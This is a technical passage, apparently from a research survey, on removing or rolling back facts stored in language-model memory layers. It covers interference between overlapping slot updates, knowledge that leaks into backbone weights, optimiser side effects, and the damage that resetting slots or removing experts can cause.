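An update can also affect an earlier one through settings that belong to the slot. In *Some Memories Must Fade*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) store facts about a single user in a LoRA adapter attached to Qwen3-1.7B. LoRA trains matrices in pairs, and the 32 columns of one matrix in each pair serve as storage places. A router program assigns each kind of fact to two columns. Writing a fact trains only those two columns, and reading it switches off the other 30.

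Of the 496 possible pairs of columns, 435 share no column with a given pair. Two facts with random pairs therefore share at least one column with a probability of 61/496, or about 12%. After 20 writes to random pairs, the chance that both columns of an old fact are untouched is about 7%.

Each column also has a lifespan $\tau$. Between events that are $\Delta t$ days apart, the program shrinks the column by a factor of

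$$e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$$

so that a fact fades unless the user repeats it. A small network, the controller, picks one of five lifespans from 25 to 20,000 days for each new fact. When two facts share a column, the newer one's lifespan replaces the older one's.

Suppose a user's profession is stored in two columns with a lifespan of 20,000 days. Left alone, the columns would lose less than half a percent of their size in 90 days. If a note about today's lunch then writes to one of them and resets its lifespan to 25 days, that column shrinks to under 3% of its size in the next 90 days. The note damages the older fact by changing the column's contents and by making the rest fade faster. To undo the note, the developer would have to restore the contents and the lifespan, and reverse the shrinking that had taken place in the meantime.

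Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tested the system on 15 simulated users with about 600 events each. It recalled long-lived facts only about a third of the time while they were still valid. They traced most of these failures to overwritten lifespans and to later writes, rather than to facts being stored too weakly. Three changes helped, each at a price:

- Keeping the longer of the two lifespans raised recall of long-lived facts by about 13 points, but the model then went on giving answers that had expired, and the overall score fell to 0.45.
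- Reserving 32 extra columns for long-lived facts raised their recall from 33% to 70%, and doubled the storage per user from 11 to 22 megabytes.
- Increasing the number of columns from 16 to 128 raised recall of long-lived facts from 52% to 82% when a program with access to the true lifespans made the decisions. Recall of short-lived facts fell from 67% to 13%.

They also argue that unrelated facts should be kept in separate columns, but related facts benefit from sharing them because repetition can then strengthen a fact and a correction can replace it. In their measurements, one write of 20 training steps was too weak for the model to recall the fact. Three such writes to the same columns gave 29% recall, and five gave 93%. When they wrote a contradicting value with at least 40 steps, the model always gave the new value.

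This benefit makes it harder to say what a rollback should do. If a user has mentioned the same habit five times and asks to delete two of the mentions, the counterfactual model is one that saw only three, which would recall the habit about 29% of the time. Recall would drop sharply even though the user never asked to delete the habit. If the user deletes a correction, the older value should come back, but the newer write has replaced it in the columns, so the developer can recover it only from a log or the original conversation. The study tested neither case, and a column in an adapter is a much larger unit than a slot, so only the mechanism carries over to slots.

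### Subtracting the logged changes

*Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) proposed unlearning by subtraction. The model's owner records which examples went into each training batch and saves the change that each batch made to the weights. To remove an example, the owner subtracts the saved change for each batch that contained it.

They acknowledged that the one-slot example is flawed because the changes from later batches depend on the batch being removed. For the same reason, *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes the guarantee as only approximate.

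How much this matters depends on how much the owner removes. Graves and colleagues tested the method on ResNet18, an image classifier, and found that accuracy stayed close to its original level when they removed 1% of the batches or fewer, but dropped quickly beyond that. Removing about 6% caused a clear loss, which a little more training on the remaining data repaired.

The method also did well against a membership attack, which identified 97% of the targeted examples before the removal and none afterwards. This doesn't quite prove that the rollback was clean. Such an attack usually flags a few examples that the model never saw, so a score of zero could mean that subtraction removed too much, as it did in the one-slot example.

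These results may be too optimistic for a stream of facts. In an image classifier, thousands of other batches teach the same classes, so they easily make up for an error in one subtraction. In Lin and colleagues' fact run, each fact comes from only one batch. If subtraction spoils a slot that a later fact also uses, nothing else in the training data will repair the damage.

Graves and colleagues saw the method's main drawback as the storage needed for all the saved changes. A memory layer does remove that drawback, because the log only has to cover the slots that each step changed.

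*To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) points out that the owner can also plan ahead by putting data that is more likely to be removed in the same batches, so that a removal affects fewer of them. With a memory layer, a developer could group documents that may have to be removed in the same way and train on them last, so that fewer later updates write to their slots.

### Retraining only the updates that overlap

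Rerunning update B gave the exact answer in the one-slot example. With many updates, the developer could use the log to find the later ones that wrote to A's slots, restore all the slots involved, and rerun only those updates. This would take much less computation than repeating the whole sequence, provided there are few updates to rerun.

The list of updates to rerun can grow through indirect overlap. If B shares a slot with A, the developer has to rerun B, which changes all of B's slots. The developer then has to rerun any update C that shares a slot with B, even if C shares none with A. By the earlier estimate for facts with 500 slots each, the first fact overlaps with about 221 later ones. Nearly all the remaining facts overlap with at least one of those, so the developer would have to repeat almost the entire run.

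With 25 slots per fact, the chance that two facts overlap falls from 22% to 0.06%. Removing the first fact would then require rerunning fewer than one other fact on average, even counting indirect overlaps. Cutting the number of slots by a factor of 20 reduces the average overlap between two facts by a factor of 400, because both facts write to fewer slots. This is a strong reason to write each fact to as few slots as it needs.

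Even then, the result is exact only if the updates the developer skips never read A's slots during training, so partial retraining usually gives a close approximation.

The developer could also limit the spread in advance, much as SISA does with its separate models, by dividing the table into, say, ten parts and having each update write to only one. Removing an update would then mean rerunning only later updates in the same part, about a tenth of the total. But a fact can only be stored in slots that its question reads. If its core set has 100 to 500 slots, any one part would contain only about 10 to 50 of them, which is too few for some facts. No one has tested the idea on a memory layer.

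### A private copy for each update

Another remedy is to give each update its own copy of every slot it changes. This works only if the developer trains each update from the original value with all the others switched off. If the developer trains B with A's change switched on, B's copy still depends on A, and removing A gives the same 1.3 as subtraction.

In the one-slot example, A alone adds 0.6, and B alone moves the slot from 1.0 to 1.6, which also adds 0.6. If the model adds up the changes when it reads the slot, deleting A's copy leaves the correct value, 1.6. But while both are present, the slot holds 2.2 instead of the 1.9 that training in sequence would have given. A third update that moved half-way to the same target as B would take the slot to 2.8, past that target of 2.2. Because independent updates are computed without regard to one another, they are easy to remove but may not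 work well together.

A model could avoid adding up the changes by reading only one copy at a time, but it would then need a way to choose the right copy for each input.

This takes as much storage as a log that saves the old values at every step, which is about half the size of the table for the fact run and many times its size for the document run. For n-gram tables, Wu suggests a version that needs less storage, in which the template rows stay fixed or each task gets its own template rows.

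### A frozen module for each update

*Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes SoLA, the system that goes furthest in keeping edits separate. SoLA gives each edit its own small LoRA module and never changes the module after training. It stores a key with each module, the hidden state of the last token of the training input. For each new input, it finds the nearest key. If the distance is below 0.01, it switches on that key's module, and otherwise the original model answers alone. To undo an edit, the developer deletes its key.

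Only one module is active while an edit trains, and the keys come from a frozen part of the model. No edit depends on earlier ones, so deletion should be exact. Merged LoRA in Wu's experiment also has one module per task, but each module trained on a backbone that already contained the earlier ones. Subtracting an old module would therefore have the same problem as subtracting A's change in the one-slot example.

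The evidence for rollback in SoLA is an illustration with five questions. The original model answered Hydra when asked which constellation contains the star Nu Cancri. It answered Cancer after the edit, and Hydra again after the key was deleted. Deleting three other edits also restored the original answers, and a fifth edit, which Luo and colleagues left in place, still worked. Their claim that this is the first reversible editing in the literature seems too broad, since SISA and amnesiac unlearning are several years older.

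Their comparison with MELO, an earlier system, is more informative about overlap. MELO groups similar edits, lets them share a module, and moves the centre of each group as new edits arrive. Luo and colleagues counted how often MELO later picked a different module from the one it had used for an edit. Mismatches increased as the centres moved more often, and accuracy fell on both edited and unedited inputs. This adds to the case for freezing the keys of a memory layer.

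Separate modules also take up space, and SoLA's storage grows with every edit. Luo and colleagues list SoLA at 0.08 million parameters in a comparison of trainable weights, which suggests that one module is this size. A thousand edits would then need about 80 million parameters, fewer than the 512 million numbers in a thousand private copies of 500 slots, although SoLA was tested on a much smaller model.

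The bigger limitation is that an input can use only one module, so a question that depends on two edits can benefit from at most one. If two edits answer the same question differently, their keys are nearly identical, and the distance between key and input can't determine which answer to use. Shared slots handle conflicting edits without any extra mechanism because the newer update overwrites the older one, but this also makes the older update hard to remove.

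## When does new knowledge settle outside the slots?

Updates that change the same slots in the table interfere with each other. A rollback can also fail if the update changed weights outside the table, because restoring the slots doesn't remove the knowledge in those weights.

### A gate and a slot

Suppose the memory layer's output is a single number, a gate times a slot. Before the update, the gate is 1.0 and the slot is 2.0, so the output is 2.0. The new fact needs an output of 3.0, and training both weights moves the gate to 1.2 and the slot to 2.5. If the developer then restores the slot to 2.0, the output is 1.2 × 2.0 = 2.4, so 40% of the update's increase remains.

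With $g$ for the gate and $v$ for the slot, the change has three parts:

$$\Delta(gv) = g\,\Delta v + v\,\Delta g + \Delta g\,\Delta v = 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1$$

Restoring the slot removes the terms that contain $\Delta v$ but leaves $v\,\Delta g$. This remaining term doesn't show up in the log of slot values, which contains only 2.0 and 2.5.

How much of the change ends up in the gate depends on the training settings. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other's value, so a large slot value makes the gate move quickly. With equal learning rates, plain gradient descent in small steps would reach 3.0 with a gate of about 1.36 and a slot of about 2.20, and 72% of the change would survive a restore. A gate of 1.2 and a slot of 2.5 result when the slot's learning rate is five times the gate's. Cheng and colleagues also multiplied the learning rate of Engram's table by five in pretraining,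 but they used the Adam optimiser, which takes different steps from those calculated here.

A real gate applies to every slot that a token reads, so the leftover change also affects slots unrelated to the update. An unrelated slot that holds 5.0 would now contribute 6.0. Engram rows are slightly different because each row supplies content and also helps compute its own gate. Restoring the row undoes both effects, so only changes to the projections around the table remain.

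### Which weights take up new facts

New knowledge can most easily settle outside the slots when the backbone is trained along with them. As a comparison, Lin and colleagues finetuned all the weights of their memory model on the trivia facts. Its loss on the GSM8K mathematics problems ended at 3.87, while sparse updates kept it below 1.5. If the loss is the usual average over tokens, the model typically gave the right next token a probability of about 2%, compared with at least 22% with sparse updates. Lin and colleagues didn't restore the slots afterwards, so we can tell that the backbone changed for the worse but not how many of the new facts it would have kept.

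An experiment on an ordinary model gives a better idea of where facts go. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, finetuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer reliably and 8,000 it could not. They repeated the training with parts of the model frozen and tested each version on other questions the original model had answered reliably.

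| Weights trained | New facts learned | Known facts in the training data | Known facts left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Dense layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All weights, no new facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

When each was trained alone, the dense layers learned nearly all the new facts and the attention layers learned almost none. The table doesn't rule out that attention holds part of a fact when both train together.

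A model with a memory layer keeps most of its dense layers. Lin and colleagues replaced one of 22, and the other 21 contain about 1 billion weights, roughly as many numbers as the slot table. If the developer lets those layers train, they have about as much room for new facts as the slots do.

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) locates facts more finely by switching chosen parts of the model to their finetuned weights at each token of a prompt, while leaving the rest as they were before finetuning. If the model then gives the new fact, those parts at those tokens are enough to produce it. In small models finetuned on synthetic data, it made little difference whether the output layer had its old or new weights, so the facts were not stored there. The paper also measures two routes to a fact, "enrichment" and "recall". After gentler finetuning that mixed in unrelated text, each route alone was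 less likely to put the right answer among the model's top five guesses. Where a model stores a fact therefore seems to depend on how it learned the fact. The same procedure could compare old and new slots in a memory model, but the models tested had no memory layer.

### What a model knows with its table switched off

In models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the table and backbone were trained together from the start. Switching the table off gives a rough idea of how joint training divides knowledge between them.

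Cheng and colleagues suppressed the table's output in a 27-billion-parameter Engram model and left the backbone unchanged. The model kept 29% to 44% of its score on tests of factual knowledge, with the lowest share on TriviaQA. It kept 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt.

*Let the Gate Decide* reports the same kind of test on two much larger models, with every row of the table set to zero. PopQA's questions are about obscure people, books and places, while those in TriviaQA and NQ-open (a version of NaturalQuestions) are more general.

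| Model and test | With the table | Without it | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, PopQA | 52.4% | 15.6% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, NQ-open | 32.7% | 23.4% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, TriviaQA | 82.8% | 68.4% | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, PopQA | 39.6% | 26.7% | 67% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, NQ-open | 32.9% | 27.8% | 84% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, TriviaQA | 75.4% | 65.7% | 87% |

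Without its table, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still wrote well-formed answers to the PopQA questions, but the facts in them were wrong. Its backbone alone could answer most of the TriviaQA questions. The much smaller Engram model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score without its table, perhaps because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's backbone, with 552 billion parameters, has room for many more facts.

Popular facts depend less on the table than obscure ones do. Storing DeepSeek's table at about one bit per number lowered scores by 6.2 points on the quarter of PopQA questions about subjects with the least-visited Wikipedia pages, and by 1.5 points on the most-visited quarter. In the Qwen model, the loss was also smallest for the most popular subjects, but it was largest for the second-least popular quarter rather than the least popular.

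None of this measures leakage from an update. A drop in score after the table is removed may also overstate what the table stores, because the backbone never learned to work without it. Cheng and colleagues focus on factual questions and reading comprehension for that reason. The answers that survive are better evidence, because they come from facts that the backbone holds, whatever the table holds, and resetting the slots would not remove them. If an update behaves like pretraining, a fact that the developer repeats many times with the backbone unfrozen is more likely to end up in the backbone than one the model sees once.

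### Leaked facts disturb similar ones

A fact in the dense layers affects some old facts much more than others. Kaplan and colleagues found this by teaching the model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all of them, up to a million. With a million name-like places, accuracy on real places that were not in the training data fell 39 percentage points from its peak. With random identifiers, it never fell more than 4 points, however many the model learned.

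They also built two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like place with pieces of the identifiers. Before any finetuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of each kind and of real cities, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. They then taught the model 10,000 places of each kind.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
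|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name built from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

To explain the pattern, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's factual memory as one large matrix that pairs a key for each subject with a direction for its answer:

$$W = \sum_x u_{\text{answer}(x)}\, k_x^\top$$

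The score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is $u_y^\top W k_x$. One training step on a new fact, with key $k_{\text{new}}$ and answer direction $u_{\text{new}}$, changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{new}} - \bar u\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ the average answer direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, because the model represents both as cities. The identifier pushes just as hard, but on a key with less overlap. Over many new facts, the disturbance to an old fact grows with their number times the average squared overlap.

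The equation correctly predicts the order of the effects but not their sizes. The random identifiers did almost no harm despite a similarity of 0.45, which is far from zero, and Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative. The account also leaves out any step that removes facts.

An update to a dense layer changes all the entries of $W$ and affects every subject whose key overlaps with the new one, whereas an update to a slot table doesn't affect an old question that selects none of the changed slots. So if a developer restores the slots changed by an update about one Italian town, but part of that update has leaked into the backbone, the leftover will probably show up in answers about other Italian towns rather than in a general test.

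Kaplan and colleagues also reduced this forgetting with a method called self-distillation. They first trained the model briefly on facts it already knew and froze a copy. For the rest of the training, they penalised the model when its probabilities on the training texts differed from the copy's. Accuracy on the known facts left out of training then fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Penalising the size of the weight changes reduced forgetting much less. Self-distillation causes less forgetting but makes the update no easier to undo, because the new facts are still in weights that every input uses.

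### Keys, gates and scaling factors

A developer who freezes the backbone may still train the weights around the slots, including the keys that determine which slot a question selects. Changing a key can teach the model a fact without changing any slot's value. Suppose a question selects slot 7, but slot 40 happens to hold a value that would produce the right answer. If training changes a key so that the question selects slot 40, the model learns the answer, and restoring the slot values would not undo this because none of them changed.

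Gupta and colleagues tried a much smaller addition. In one version of their model, training could also adjust the number that scales each memory layer's output, which began at 0.01. The model has three memory layers, so this adds three weights, far too few to hold medical facts. But if a layer's scale rises from 0.01 to 0.012, the output of every slot in that layer rises by a fifth for every input, even if the slot has been restored to its earlier values.

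Saving these weights too is enough to undo the latest update, and it takes little storage. Gupta and colleagues' three memory modules have about 52 million weights, of which 44 million are slot values, so a copy of the remaining keys and projections takes about 32 megabytes. An older update is harder to undo. Every input uses the same gate and scale, so each later update that trains them changes the same numbers, as if every update wrote to one slot. The choice between restoring and subtracting is therefore the same as for overlapping updates, with the largest possible overlap.

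### What the optimiser moves

Masking the gradient of a slot doesn't always keep the slot still. An optimiser with momentum keeps a running total $m$ of past gradients $g$ and moves each weight $w$ by that total:

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,m$$

Suppose one batch selects a slot and no later batch does. On the first step, the slot moves by $\eta g$. On the next step its gradient is zero, but momentum still moves it by $0.9\,\eta g$, then by $0.81\,\eta g$, and so on, for a total of $10\,\eta g$. Nine tenths of the movement therefore happens after the slot has left the mask. In a run like the one with trivia facts, with one step per fact, most of the first fact's change to the table would happen while the model trains on the next few dozen facts. The log therefore has to cover slots outside the mask.

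Adam, which is AdamW without the weight decay, divides the running average of the gradients by the square root of the average squared gradient, so weights with small gradients still move. With the usual settings, a slot that receives a single gradient late in a long run moves about 3 times the learning rate on that step and about 32 times the learning rate in all, regardless of the gradient's size. So a slot that barely matters to the new fact moves as far as one that matters a great deal.

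AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever its gradient. With the weight decay of 0.1 that Lin and colleagues used for their dense baselines, and the learning rate and length of Gupta and colleagues' medical run, the weights in a slot that no batch selected would shrink by about a quarter.

Lin and colleagues used plain gradient descent, which avoids these effects, but Gupta and colleagues kept AdamW. They describe setting the gradient of the unselected rows to zero at a step, and write that these rows are frozen for that step. Standard AdamW can still move rows whose gradient is zero, so whether the rows stayed still depends on whether the code also blocked the optimiser's own movement. They don't report the weight decay either, and none of their results should be attributed to this effect without checking the code.

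Changing the optimiser does not fix dense finetuning. When Lin and colleagues trained an ordinary model on the facts with plain gradient descent, the best full-finetuning run reached an F1 of 0.65 on the new facts, compared with over 0.7 for sparse updates. That run's F1 on NaturalQuestions was 0.01, compared with 0.14 in runs that had barely changed the model, and its GSM8K loss was 3.5, compared with 1.5. The local updates and the optimiser seem to help together.

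The released tables were also trained with different optimisers. Cheng and colleagues used Adam with no weight decay. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a momentum-based update followed by Sinkhorn balancing, which usually means rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix in turn. If the rescaling works across slots, the step for one slot also depends on other slots. A developer who uses the same settings for later updates should compare the whole table before and after each update, or apply the mask to the final step as well as to the gradient.

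### Facts that return in later data

Even a perfect log can't cover a fact that reaches the model again by another path. Suppose update A teaches a fact, and the text of a later update B also contains it. If B's text comes from an independent document, the counterfactual model would have learned the fact from B anyway, so a clean rollback of A should leave B's copy in place. But B's text may exist only because the model had learned A, for instance if the developer trained on the model's own answers to users. The counterfactual model would not have written those answers, so a clean rollback has to remove that copy too.

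The developer can't tell from the slot values which of the two happened without a record of where each training text came from, and in particular which version of the model wrote it. This record matters more when the training text is synthetic. In their document experiment, Lin and colleagues trained on generated rewritings of each passage. If a developer used the updated model to rewrite the next passages, facts from one update could pass into the next.

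Self-distillation would create a similar path if the frozen copy included update A. Later training would then pull the model towards the copy's probabilities, including those for unwanted facts, at least on texts that touch on those facts. This did not arise in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments because they made their copy before the model saw any new facts, but it would arise if a developer made a fresh copy before each update.

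Restoring A's slot can also remove too much. In the example with one gate and one slot, the output is already 3.0 when the independent document, B, arrives. The prediction is right, so the gradient is zero and training on B changes nothing. If the developer restores A's slot, the fact disappears, although the counterfactual model would have learned it from B. The developer would have to train on B again to put it back.

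AI agents that keep notes between sessions have the same difficulty. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, survey 435 works on such agents and describe how a deleted record can survive in something the agent derived from it, such as a summary. They list deletion propagation and the ability to trace a rollback among five properties that such a system should preserve, and call rollback the rarest capability in the life of stored state. The agents' stores are mostly ordinary files and databases, which a program can search for copies, whereas finding a copy of a fact among the slots is harder.

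### Confining knowledge during training

Several groups have tried to force a kind of knowledge into chosen weights while a model trains, so that a developer can delete it later. Cloud and colleagues introduced the idea as gradient routing in 2024. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined it into selective gradient masking. They reserve a few attention heads and dense-layer units in every block for the unwanted subject and treat each training text according to its label:

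- For text on the unwanted subject, the model uses all its weights to predict, but only the reserved weights change.
- For text labelled as ordinary, the reserved weights are set to zero while the model predicts, so the rest learns to do without them.
- For text without a clear label, training proceeds as usual.

Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero at the end. The original method blocked gradients at the activations, the numbers that pass between layers, and only in some layers. They say this disturbs the gradients of other weights and lets text on the unwanted subject change the matrices that write each layer's result back into the hidden state.

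One experiment tested whether the new version could remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish. The reserved weights were one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 dense units. To imitate labelling errors, the experiment left varying shares of the Spanish text unlabelled. At every error rate, the new version removed more Spanish than gradient routing and damaged the English less. Leaving the labelled Spanish text out of training gave better English, but the model then learned Spanish quickly from the unlabelled text.

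Leakage from unlabelled Spanish text into the ordinary weights fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The trend is encouraging, but a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is far outside that range. The unlabelled Spanish text also changed mainly the reserved weights, though nothing forced it to. It seems that once some weights hold a subject, new text on that subject tends to change the same weights. If slots behave in the same way, a repeated fact may settle mostly in the slots that already hold it, where a restore can undo it.

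In a second experiment they removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters that had trained on English Wikipedia. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. They then finetuned the model on biology again to see how quickly the knowledge would return. The model needed 92 million tokens to match one that had never lost the knowledge, as did a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. A model that had unlearned biology after training using a method called RMU needed only 13 million, which suggests that much of its knowledge was still there.

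The mask in sparse updates works on the same principle, since all the weights help with the prediction but only some of them change. With selective masking, though, the developer has to know the unwanted subject before training begins and can delete only that subject. To be able to remove any one of a thousand facts, the developer would have to reserve separate weights for each, which brings back the extra storage and missed connections of private copies.

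### Is a frozen backbone enough?

Developers can prevent leakage through training by freezing everything except the slot values. If they use plain gradient descent, no other weight can change, and a checksum of the backbone, keys and gates can confirm that none did. Overlapping updates and copies of the fact in later data remain a problem, because they involve the slots themselves.

Freezing weights limits where new knowledge can leak, but it also limits where the model can learn, which may be why Gupta and colleagues' sparse updates did worse than full finetuning on the medical questions. It also doesn't protect what the model learned from earlier updates, as Wu's comparison showed when the model drifted on tasks it had already learned.

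The weights around the slots also have to be good enough to use what an update writes. *User as Engram* reports recall close to 100% for 100 to 1,000 facts when each fact's rows are trained independently. Recall depended on the size of the table and how long the small model had pretrained. After 500 million tokens of pretraining, a table with 10 million parameters scored 1.00 on one recall test, and one with 51 million scored 0.62, because each slot in the larger table had received less training. Training the frozen parts a little more would help but also let knowledge leak into them.

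Most of these tests involve facts. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant could instead look up facts in documents when needed, and they would like to use the slots to teach coding and reasoning next. Nobody has shown that a model can learn such skills from slot values alone.

The experiment by Kaplan and colleagues suggests a compromise, because the attention layers could learn how to answer without learning the new facts. They also finetuned the model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. Training only attention raised the model's preferred rate in AlpacaEval, which compares answers to instructions, from 38.8% to 47.2%. Training all the weights raised it to 50.5%. Accuracy on known facts fell 0.9 points from its peak with attention-only training, compared with 7.4 points with full training. A developer could train attention for behaviour and slots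 for facts, and restore only the slots to remove a fact. The model would keep its skills, but removing an update completely would also require undoing its attention changes, which every later update would have built on. Nobody has tried this combination in a model with a memory layer.

A frozen backbone also protects a rollback only while it stays frozen. If the developer later finetunes the whole model, the dense layers adjust to the updated slots, as the gate did to the slot in the small example. Restoring the slots after that leaves a mismatch even if the backbone was never trained on the original text, so any removal has to come before the next round of full training.

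## When does a reset damage what the model knew before?

A reset can leave some of the new knowledge in the model if the update also changed weights outside the slots. It can also make the model lose things it knew before the update. Restoring a slot's old value repairs any damage the update did by writing to that slot, but not damage from the reset itself.

### Damage from the update and damage from the reset

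Suppose a slot holds a single number, 3.0, and an unrelated input reads it with a weight of 0.5. The slot then contributes 1.5 to that input. An update changes the slot to 3.4.

| What happens to the slot | Value | Contribution to the unrelated input | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before the update) | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| The update changes it | 3.4 | 1.7 | +0.2 |
| The developer restores it | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
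| The developer zeroes it | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| The developer sets it to a random value, here −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.5 |

Zeroing the slot does over seven times as much damage on this input as the update did. If $s$ is the weight of the read, $v$ the old value and $\delta$ the change from the update, the layer's output is off by $s\delta$ after the update and by $-sv$ after zeroing. Zeroing is therefore worse for old knowledge than leaving the update in place whenever the old value is larger than the change. Setting the slot to a random value of about the same size as the old one is even worse, with an average error about 1.4 times that of zeroing.

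The change can also be larger than the old value. In Wu's Delta N-gram, the patches on eight formatting rows grew to several times the size of the pretrained values. Zeroing those rows would have left the model closer to its original state than the patches did. Clearing the patches, however, removes the error altogether.

### What zeroing deletes

How much a developer loses by zeroing a slot depends on what pretraining stored there. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next already relies on the rows of its table, while the table that Wu added to Llama-3-8B started at zero, so Llama's existing knowledge doesn't depend on it. Zeroing a row in the Llama table after a single update restores its earlier value, and zeroing the whole table restores the original Llama model. In the Qwen table, zeroing a row also deletes what pretraining put there.

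Wu's measurements fit this difference. After seven tasks, the average drift on mathematics and code was 6% with the added table and 21% with the pretrained one. Wu suggests that writing to an empty table disturbs a model less than editing rows it already uses. The two experiments also differed in model, learning rate and number of training steps, so the table may not account for the whole gap.

In a pretrained table, resetting the chat-template rows does the most damage. If a developer with no log zeroed every row that one of Wu's tasks had changed, the model would lack the pretrained template values in every later conversation.

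Resetting less busy rows can also do damage. By the earlier estimate, about ten three-token phrases from pretraining share an average row in the Qwen table. Zeroing the eight rows of one rare new phrase would therefore erase one row used by each of roughly 80 old phrases. Each old phrase would still have 15 of the 16 rows that the model reads at that position, so the damage would be widespread but probably slight.

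With learned keys, the damage depends on how the developer chose the slots for the update. Zeroing a slot is likely to affect more general text if more background batches read it. A selection rule such as TF-IDF therefore matters a lot if the developer has to zero the slots, although it has no bearing on restoring the latest update. The rule still gives little protection to rare old facts. Zeroing a slot that held one would delete the fact without any visible change on ordinary text.

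### Deleting key-value pairs

In *Low Compute Unlearning via Sparse Representations*, Shah, Träuble and colleagues (2023) removed entries from an image classifier's lookup tables, which are much like a memory layer. A frozen, pretrained encoder turns each picture into vectors, which the model looks up in 256 tables of 4,096 key-value pairs each, about a million pairs in total. The model averages the values it finds to choose a class. Training changes only the values.

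To make the model forget a class, they ran that class's training pictures through it and recorded which pairs the model selected. They then blocked either the most frequently selected pairs or every pair that a random sample of the pictures had selected. Both methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% in every test, across four data sets and two encoders. Accuracy on the other classes changed by between −0.36% and +0.45% of its original value.

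On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, completely forgetting one class required deleting up to 180,000 pairs, or 17% of the table. Accuracy on the other nine classes rose from 92.61% to 92.94%, possibly because the model could no longer mistake their pictures for the forgotten class.

This is the best evidence that a developer can delete many entries from a sparse table without harming the rest, but deletion is riskier in a language model than in this classifier. Shah and colleagues attribute their result to how well the table separates the classes, so that each class mostly uses its own pairs. When a language model processes a sentence about a cat in a sitcom, it also reads slots that it needs for English in general.

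Removing more classes did cause damage. In tests that deleted up to ten of the 100 classes in a second data set, CIFAR-100, accuracy on the remaining classes dropped significantly after about six or eight deletions, depending on the method.

Blocking a pair also differs from zeroing it, because the model selects the next nearest key in place of the blocked one. In the earlier example of one read, slots 7 and 40 had scores of 2 and 1. Suppose the next best slot, 12, has a score of 0.5.

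- After zeroing slot 7, the output is $0.27\,v_{40}$. Slot 7 still takes up 73% of the weight but contributes nothing.
- After blocking slot 7, the output is $0.62\,v_{40} + 0.38\,v_{12}$. The weights still sum to 1, but slot 12 now contributes although the model would not have read it before.

Which of the two does less harm depends on whether neighbouring slots hold similar content. They do in the image classifier, because neighbouring pairs tend to belong to the same class. Shah and colleagues point out that this makes their method unsuitable for removing a single picture, because the model would use neighbouring pairs, which also contain information about the class, and give the same answer as before.

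### Removing a few experts

Mixture-of-experts models offer a second comparison, because they use some experts much more than others. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, measured the average weight that three such models gave to each expert on exam questions in nine subject areas. In every layer, they compared the lists of top experts for each area. The overlap between two lists (experts on both divided by experts on either) averaged about 0.87 in all three models. A small group of experts therefore received most of the weight whatever the subject.

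Wang and colleagues conclude from examining examples that this group handles sentence structure and reasoning, while less-used experts handle specialist knowledge. Lin and colleagues suggested the same division for slots. But an expert's high weight doesn't show how much the model would lose without it, because other experts might be able to do the same work.

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed experts whose output contained extremely large numbers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest outputs of the top three experts were 744, 540 and 430, while the fourth's was 63.5. The researchers made the model skip these experts whenever it selected them, then repeated the test with the same number of experts chosen at random.

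| Model | Experts removed | Average score before | After removing them | After removing as many at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

The scores for DeepSeek-R1 come from harder reasoning tests. Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on such tests also fell, from 69.4 to 4.0, and on mathematics problems the model nearly always repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

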